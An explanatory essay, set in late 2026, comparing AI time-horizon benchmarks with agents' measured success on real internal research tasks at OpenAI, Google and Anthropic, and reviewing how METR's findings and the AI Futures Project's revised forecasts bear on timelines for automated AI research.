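A family's trend can also look more certain than it is. When AISI removed any single model from its February data, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the estimate from three months earlier was 8 months. Growth over a year is 2.8 times with a doubling time of 8 months and 5.9 times with one of 4.7 months.

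On self-checkable tasks, the time horizon may stop being a useful measure. Greenblatt expected the 50% horizon on these tasks to reach years to decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon to be only hours or days. If the two are one working year and two working days, the odds of success fall gradually with task length, with a slope of about 0.32. If they are ten years and half a day, the slope is 0.18. In its 2025 analysis, METR excluded benchmarks on which most models had slopes below 0.25, because task length was too weak a predictor of success.

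People can also disagree about which family a task belongs to. It may not be clear whether a program needs new ideas until someone has written it, and a task becomes self-checkable when models learn to write good enough tests for it. Anyone who sorts the tasks after seeing the results is likely to put the models' successes in the easy family, which makes the gap look larger. Raters who haven't seen the results could sort the tasks instead.

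Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research depend on how much of that research is easy to check. Greenblatt thinks writing fast code for a precisely specified experiment and building straightforward internal tools are easy to check, but most machine-learning research is not, because it needs either expensive test runs or a good deal of judgement. He still raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He did not classify building RL environments, because it is hard to verify that an environment is sound and unclear how much harm it does if many are badly flawed.

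## Work inside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compared with the charts

Greenblatt estimated, from judgement and a few trials, that time horizons are two to three times shorter on AI companies' own work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI and Google have since published how often agents succeed at requests from their own researchers. The benchmark trend implies horizons tens of times longer than those results do. Anthropic has released less detail about its researchers' tasks, but it gave METR access to internal data on its pace of progress, and METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled.

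### How OpenAI scores its researchers' requests

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, covers requests that people in its research organisation gave to coding agents between January and July. OpenAI sorted the requests by the estimated time a person would need and used an AI agent to judge whether each one succeeded. It left out requests with an uncertain outcome and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

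Leaving out the uncertain cases probably makes the agents look slightly better than they are. Work with a clear outcome is easier to judge and often easier to do, so the sample leans towards checkable tasks, though much less than a benchmark does. OpenAI also counted human interventions separately, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one, whereas METR's agents get no help.

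The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) extends the record to October. It reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

Success depended on the kind of work as much as on its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs, 35% of requests to launch them, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, adds success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments to train and evaluate models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates for the broader categories of communication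 (69%), analysis (58%) and research infrastructure (43%).

### Horizons from four percentages

METR's formula can convert OpenAI's success rates into rough time horizons. In March the odds of success were 0.30 on the shorter tasks and 0.15 on the longer ones, so doubling the length halved the odds. In October they were 0.85 and 0.54, so doubling the length cut the odds by only a little over a third. The conversion assumes that a typical task in each group lies at the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 for the longer) and that the same pattern continues for shorter tasks. The 50% horizon is then the task length at which the odds are 1, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are 4.

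| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's 131-day trend. The 80% horizon hardly moved, because the agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length.

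The 80% horizons are uncertain because they are far shorter than the task lengths used to calculate them. Because of rounding in the published percentages alone, the March figure could be anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes and the October figure from 13 to 21 minutes. The 50% horizon is steadier, with a doubling time of four to six months.

iXBT also reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At five points per doubling, that predicts a 3.8-fold increase in the time horizon between March and October. Real work fell behind the prediction at both success rates, by about half a doubling at 50% and one and a half doublings at 80%.

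### Naam's argument

The technology writer Ramez Naam used the same data for a much broader criticism. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he argues that benchmark charts are "badly misleading" about what agents can do now and how fast they are improving. He converts index scores into METR-style horizons, counting every five points as a doubling, and compares them with 80% horizons from the companies' charts. Those 80% horizons are 9 minutes for Google, from a chart that accompanied its Gemini Argon model, and 16 minutes for OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

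Those ratios imply that the benchmarks predicted about 6 hours at Google and 9 at OpenAI, but METR measured neither figure. The highest 80% horizon that Naam cites from its chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Measured against 4 hours, the gap is 27-fold at Google and 15-fold at OpenAI, although OpenAI's researchers probably had stronger models by October. Some of the 33-fold gap therefore depends on the assumption that five index points still equal one doubling, well beyond the range in which METR can check it.

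Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The unadjusted calculation above also gives 16 minutes, but the match is partly luck, because that calculation uses two task lengths while Naam had OpenAI's monthly charts.

His claim that the gap is widening rests on OpenAI's data alone, because Google has published data for only one period. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark extrapolations predicted. The four percentages support the direction of his finding, but the shortfall is much smaller at the 50% level, and extrapolating from that measure alone would still predict rapid growth. OpenAI also changed its method between the September and November releases, so joining the two series would mix a change in measurement with a change in ability.

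### Which tasks researchers hand over

Researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change as the agents improve. According to iXBT, OpenAI warns that its success rates partly reflect this. For example, if agents succeed at 79% of monitoring requests and 25% of requests for serving code, and monitoring makes up a fifth of the delegated work, the overall rate is 36%. If monitoring's share grows to half, the overall rate rises to 52%, even though the agents have not improved at either task.

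Success rates on internal work can also understate improvement, which would support the benchmarks' defenders. OpenAI found in September that its researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often. Among tasks of similar length, they may also have moved on to harder problems, which would lower the success rate. Without a fixed set of requests, outsiders can't tell which effect was larger.

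METR had the same difficulty in its experiments on programmers' productivity. It reported in a February update (METR, 2026) that many developers now refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably made the measured speed-up too small. METR also found its time records unreliable for people who ran several agents at once. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were doing this by mid-October.

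### Whose hours count

Kwa and colleagues base a task's length on how many hours it would take a newcomer, while OpenAI's September post defines length only as the estimated time a human would take. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, they will be much shorter for the same work. METR's maintainers, for example, were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors.

A correction of that size would reduce Naam's gap from 33-fold to between 2-fold and 7-fold. Naam mentions a 10-fold difference between experts and newcomers, which would leave a gap of about 3-fold, close to Greenblatt's estimate. No correction is needed if OpenAI's estimates are already for newcomers.

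Whether to measure a task by an insider's or an outsider's time depends on the question. A company that replaces a researcher's labour saves the researcher's 16 minutes, however long an outsider would have needed. Naam's numbers are therefore the relevant ones for forecasting automation, and a model's ignorance of the company's code is part of what holds automation back. Judging whether training on benchmark-like tasks has inflated the charts requires human times from the same kind of worker for both the company's tasks and the charts. A difference in background knowledge also can't explain a widening gap unless its effect grows with task length.

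### The choice between 50% and 80%

Popular comparisons make the gap look larger by using time horizons at different success rates. If the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra is a 50% horizon, it is 150 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, but only 18 times the 50% horizon of 2.2 hours implied by the company's data. Naam avoids this by taking 80% horizons for both.

An 80% horizon estimated from real requests can be too low because some requests can't be completed. METR removes tasks with confusing instructions, but colleagues and customers often send them. If a tenth of OpenAI's requests were impossible, dropping them raises the implied 80% horizon from 13 to 15 minutes in March and from 16 to 26 in October. The effect is larger in October because a stronger model fails fewer of the feasible requests, so the impossible ones make up more of its failures. An unadjusted horizon would therefore understate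 progress more as models improved. The adjusted horizon still grew 1.7 times over seven months, well below the benchmark prediction of 3.8. Naam tested several such adjustments and found that his conclusions barely changed.

The low 80% horizon is still useful evidence about autonomy. Someone has to check the results of an agent that fails one request in five, and a researcher who runs sixteen agents has many results to check. But an agent that fails on the first attempt can still be useful. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or in a separate question 40% of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents for three months.

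### Faster progress at Anthropic

Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company has not published task results in similar detail. Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put that share at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. This measure tracks how the company divides work between people and Claude, and it doesn't include task lengths or failure rates that could be compared with OpenAI's.

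Anthropic was more cautious about how much its progress had sped up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher value plausible. METR, which had read that version, calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

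METR's staff then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Zvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main findings at length (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

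The doubling comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which its models' scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This estimate depends heavily on models that Anthropic has not released. Zvi notes that public models alone would support a one-time jump with no lasting change of pace.

This is good evidence that benchmark progress accelerated at one company, but much weaker evidence about the work Naam has in mind, because the index consists of benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's own warning that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

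METR thinks, with much uncertainty, that Anthropic's use of AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Naam instead points to Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the change. These explanations overlap, since spending covers staff, data and experiments as well as training compute.

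Help from AI could also raise the boost. Claude may be speeding up the search for better training methods, the production of practice tasks that resemble the index's tests, or both. Either would lift the index. OpenAI's 29% success rate on building environments suggests that agents still build them poorly without supervision, but a researcher can finish sooner by repairing an agent's rough draft than by starting from nothing.

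Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from every company. METR suggests that either the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the second explanation is right, a boost from such tuning would be a smaller problem at Anthropic than elsewhere. OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year is only modestly faster than the 14 that Epoch estimates for leading models since late 2024.

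Other evidence from inside Anthropic doesn't depend on benchmarks, but it is weak. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people answered quickly and one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company. In July, Kwa (2026) analysed Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that, under standard economic models, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This assumes that new code is as good as old code, line for line, but METR's merge study found that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that pass tests. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his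 assumptions.

Outsiders can't check whether METR saw better evidence than this, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the removal made METR's work harder to verify, but said details of what drives the speed-up could help others go faster.

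### Simple benchmarks or targeted training

Benchmarks would differ from work even if developers had never trained on anything like them. Lee notes that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that goals shift along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Epoch AI contrasts adapting a small language model, the kind of task in METR's suite, with coordinating five projects at once in a codebase of a million lines, without a clear criterion for success.

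Such differences could stay the same from one model to the next, whereas a boost from training can grow. The seven months of OpenAI data give a rough limit on that growth. The index predicted 1.9 doublings in that period, while the 50% horizon on real work rose by 1.4 doublings. If the whole difference were boost, about a quarter of the benchmark growth would be spurious, or between a tenth and two-fifths after allowing for rounding. The true share could be outside that range, since changes in delegation could have moved the real-work figure either way. A widening gap also doesn't prove that training caused it, because models may improve more slowly on work that needs judgement.

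OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work fits poorly with the idea that targeted training explains all of agents' progress. Developers buy large numbers of software environments, yet agents did worst at writing code for serving systems. They did best at monitoring runs, which the well-known coding benchmarks don't test. Serving code depends on private systems and is expensive to test, so the weak result there is consistent with benchmarks having always left out the hard parts. But monitoring may just be easier, and OpenAI's percentages don't control for task length.

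Developers could separate the two causes with data they already hold or could collect.

| Test | If benchmarks were always simpler than work | If targeted training caused the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Run models from 2024, 2025 and 2026 on one fixed sample of real requests | similar gap for every generation | wider gap for newer models |
| Rewrite real requests with full background and clear goals, in a format nobody trains on | success close to the benchmark level | success still well below it |
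| Test one model before and after RL on benchmark-like environments | both horizons rise by a similar number of doublings | the benchmark horizon rises more |

The fixed sample would also remove the effect of changes in what researchers delegate. A company would have to save the code, data and conversation from the time of each researcher's request, then have people judge the results, since many can't be checked automatically. If the gap widened, comparing the model before and after RL would show whether training was responsible. That comparison is the most direct of the three, and developers already have the intermediate model versions it needs.

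## How the AI Futures Project and other forecasters adjust the trend

Until a developer publishes tests like these, forecasters who extend the trend have to correct it by judgement. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, explains its corrections in more detail than most. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which coding agents speed up AI research enough for AI to pass the human level in mid-2027 and reach superintelligence by early 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group has since rebuilt the model behind its dates and revised its forecasts three times in 2026.

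### From a time horizon to an automated coder

The model's main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. To predict its arrival from METR's chart, the forecasters must estimate what time horizon it requires, how fast the horizon is growing now, and how that rate will change.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April, Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he required from three years to one year, or about 2,000 working hours, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He estimated the current doubling time at 4 months, and his colleague Eli Lifland estimated 4.5. Both had used 5.5 months until METR enlarged its task suite and the newest models continued the fast trend.

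The required horizon also has to allow for the real-work gap, the ratio between a model's horizon on a benchmark and its horizon on actual work. Company work is messier than METR's tasks, so a model might need a very long horizon on the tests to handle much shorter assignments. Kokotajlo's cut in the required horizon from three years to one has the same effect on the date as removing a threefold gap, saving 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his doubling time. His shorter doubling time matters more. Going from a 4-hour horizon to one year takes about nine doublings, which is 49 months at the old doubling time and 36 at the new one.

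It is hard to say what a horizon of a year or more would mean. Thomas Kwa, in his January note for METR, points out that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most jobs that take months involve working with other people. None of the tasks involves interacting with a person. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets normal feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job alone. METR's tests can't distinguish these two cases.

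The third choice, how the doubling time changes, has the largest effect. An AI that could do any job a person can do would have no finite horizon, so at some point the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially. Kwa considers this a good argument, but nobody knows when the faster growth would begin. In the AI Futures Model, the Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor parameter determines whether each doubling is easier or harder than the one before. Kwa writes that this parameter alone can move the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data for setting it.

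A simplified calculation shows why changes in doubling time matter so much. It starts from Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 4 hours, assumes that the next doubling takes 4 months, and changes the length of each later doubling by a fixed percentage.

| Each doubling compared with the one before (illustrative) | Months until a one-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 17 |
| 10% shorter | 24 |
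| the same | 36 |
| 10% longer | 54 |
| 20% longer | 83 |

The real model applies the change to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, instead of calendar time, but the small change compounds in the same way. Two forecasters could agree on every point METR has measured and still make forecasts that differ by five years.

### Coding speed-up and revenue

By August the group had concluded that its original method had "huge weaknesses". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that they did not know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to estimate how capable an Automated Coder must be, and gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

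An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months. That makes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

This method largely avoids the problem of inflated benchmarks, because practice on benchmark-like tasks raises uplift only if it helps engineers work faster. But estimates of the present uplift vary widely. METR's study of programmers found 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably an underestimate, while an Anthropic staff survey in April averaged 4. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers stay the same, these estimates give very different dates.

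| Present uplift | Automated Coder arrives (counting from August 2026) |
|---|---|
| 1.04 | spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | spring 2029 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | May 2028 |
| 4 | September 2027 |

Benchmarks also influence the forecasters' estimate of the doubling time. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend of Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Kokotajlo chose 5 months because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, whose judgement he respects, thought growth was slower.

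The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index, and the forecasters extend this relation to the revenue they would expect of a company with an Automated Coder. The relation already accounts for training on benchmark-like environments if that training has always contributed the same share of the index's growth, but if the share is rising, the index will reach a given score before revenue reaches the level the relation predicts. The forecasters expect revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's had been growing tenfold.

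Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and took this as some reason for confidence. But the methods share one forecast of effective compute and differ only in how much of it an Automated Coder needs. In a footnote to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecasters admit that they may have subconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views.

### The revisions of 2026

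*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) introduced a new model that puts full coding automation about three to five years later than the AI 2027 model did, in large part because the forecasters now expected less help from AI in research before coding was fully automated. They later moved their dates earlier.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
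|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August ranges were very wide, with Lifland's 10% to 90% range running from June 2027 to October 2070. He sets his dates later than the model's because it may contain unknown mistakes and because it assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms. He suspects that data will slow progress somewhat, at least if synthetic data is hard to rely on. The supply of good training environments is directly relevant to that concern. Brendan Halstead, whose median was January 2029, lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

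The largest change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its report on Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focused on a more advanced milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which would let a company do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. All of the forecasters now expected it to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

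They read METR's report as showing that AI had progressed 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress until AI has enough research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
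| Extend staff members' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Only the last method accounts for automation speeding up further progress. The date it gives moves later when the forecasters also require the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because many of the runs that reached 1.7 by November had been accelerating faster than that.

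The 1.7 comes mainly from METR's figure of a 1.9-fold acceleration in the growth of Anthropic's benchmark index, with 80% of the acceleration credited to AI (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 is about 1.7). If a boost from benchmark-like training contributed none of the index's growth before October 2025 and a quarter of it afterwards, general ability would have grown only 1.4 times as fast as before, and the speed-up from AI would be about 1.3. If the boost contributed a quarter of the growth in both periods, general ability would still have accelerated 1.9-fold. An inflated index therefore weakens the November forecast only if the boost's share of the growth has risen.

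Lifland and colleagues wrote the update quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They also noted that staff reports may be too bullish, and they could not determine why their model had failed to anticipate the acceleration. Tom Davidson, whose simple model they used as another check, agrees that timelines should shorten a lot if METR's report is right. Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) treats the chance that AI progress keeps accelerating after full automation as a separate question, and considers the report weaker evidence on that question.

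Others were less convinced. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought METR's heavily redacted report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and is among the most alarmed, also wanted far more concrete evidence made public.

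### A temporary boost from scaling RL

The fast trend may also be temporary. In *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forecaster argues that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year because developers were rapidly increasing the computing power they use for RL. That increase can't continue at the same pace once RL takes up a large share of total computing power.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year, while RL compute starts at 5% of the total and grows sixteenfold a year. RL's share rises to 20% after one year and 80% after two. Soon after that, RL compute can grow no faster than the total, so any progress that depended on its faster growth slows down.

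The essay predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, returning to the old seven-month doubling time. Developers would keep their earlier gains. Two years of 3.5-month doublings leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, which is roughly two years of extra progress at the old rate. But a forecaster who extended the faster trend would predict dates that are too early, even if every measured horizon were accurate and the gains carried over fully to real work.

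Some readers thought the slowdown had already begun. On METR's chart of 80% horizons, the trend line seemed to return to its earlier slope after o3, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell on that line. One commenter suggested that noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons, and another reported that some METR staff thought so too.

So far the evidence is mostly against the prediction. The essay's chart shows doubling times returning to seven months by the end of 2026, but the rate reported in November was 3.6 months. Epoch's index also rose in a straight line through the summer. The best evidence for a slowdown comes from OpenAI's research requests, where the 80% horizon implied by the company's success rates barely grew between March and October. The boost from RL may still have faded, with help from AI in research replacing it. METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's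 acceleration fits this explanation, but it fits others too.

### Greenblatt on better environments

In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt argued against the view, common in 2025, that progress would jump once developers replaced their poor training environments with good ones. He thought that better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, and would drive more. But a steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which looks huge to the people working on it, and progress would slow without the next one. Companies that spend more on environments also take effort away from something nearly as useful, so the trend continues at about the same pace.

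He also considered whether AI might soon build high-quality environments by itself and start a feedback loop. He expected a gradual effect, because AI would first help people build mediocre environments. He guessed that engineers need a few days to build a new class of good environments, so AI would need an 80% horizon of at least 24 hours to do it mostly alone. He expected AI to reach that horizon in about three years. OpenAI's data fit this so far, since its agents still fail at most requests to build environments.

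If environments are already part of the trend, as he argues, then so is the boost they give to benchmark scores. Extending the trend therefore assumes that developers will keep increasing that boost at the same rate. Greenblatt expected models to perform better on easily checked tasks than their usefulness in real work would suggest, though he still thought they would be very useful.

He forecast from the trend that within three years AI would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. A line from GPT-5's horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025 to 167 hours, or a work month, three years later doubles every 6.5 months and reaches about 14 hours in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a work week is 1.5 doublings above that line. Progress has clearly been faster than he expected, but this does not show that he was wrong about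 environments, because a jump due to them would look the same on the chart as faster research or a growing boost.

### A constant gap and a growing gap

How much a forecaster should worry about the real-work gap depends mostly on whether it is growing. For illustration, if today's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, reaching an arbitrary target of 2,000 hours, a working year, takes 5.6 doublings. That is about 20 months at a doubling time of 3.6 months and about 40 months at a doubling time of seven months.

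If the horizon on real work is a third as long and stays that way, the target is 1.6 doublings further off. That adds less than six months at the faster rate and 11 months at the slower one.

A growing gap slows every later doubling. Between March and October, the gap at OpenAI grew by about half a doubling at a 50% success rate (one doubling every 14 months) and by one and a half doublings at an 80% success rate (one every 4.7 months).

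| Real-work gap, with the benchmark horizon doubling every 3.6 months (illustrative) | Months until a 2,000-hour horizon on real work |
|---|---|
| No gap | 20 |
| No gap today, but one that doubles every 14 months | 27 |
| Threefold and constant | 26 |
| Threefold and doubling every 14 months | 35 |
| Threefold and doubling every 4.7 months | 114 |

If there is no gap today but one opens and doubles every 14 months, it would delay the date slightly more than a constant threefold gap would. If the gap is already threefold and grows at the same rate, it delays the date by 15 months. In the last row, the forecast goes from less than two years to more than nine.

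The nine years is a rough figure, because seven months is a short record and changes in delegation may account for part of the gap's growth. But forecasters have spent much more effort on how large the gap is than on how fast it is changing, even though the rate of change affects the date far more. Naam extends his criticism of the benchmark charts to the AI 2027 scenario, which he thinks also overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

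### The forecasters' record

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that most forecasters had expected slower progress. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

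In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which polls experts and superforecasters, similarly concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel was substantially underestimating progress. This evidence is not conclusive, because environment-targeted training may have raised benchmark scores more than ability. If so, some of the cautious experts were more accurate about real work than their record suggests.

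*Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes how Cotra revised a forecast within weeks. In mid-January, her median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40. METR then estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra now guessed that the longest horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

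In early September, GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon reached 40 hours, the 80th percentile of her January forecast for the end of December. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will be a little over 80 hours by then. Her January median was therefore much too low, and her February guess looks slightly high.

Greenblatt's forecasts have been both too high and too low. In his 2025 post, he wrote that at the start of that year he had been too bullish about a jump from scaling up RL. According to Zvi, he then expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

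The AI Futures Project also grades AI 2027 against what has happened since. In April it judged that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in August at 70 to 90%. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while the project's own estimate of how much AI had sped up research was only 17% of what it had predicted. Someone from the project replied that revenue, which had been at 80%, had since passed the prediction. Revenue is better evidence than benchmark scores here, because a developer can't raise it by training a model to do well on a test.

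In the August grading, the forecasters also recorded a miss because China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described. The research speed-up scored low because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. By November they thought the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland had set his 2025 median at 2030 when that year's model gave December 2028, and in August he still thought 2030 looked closer to right. By November his median for the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher was 2027.
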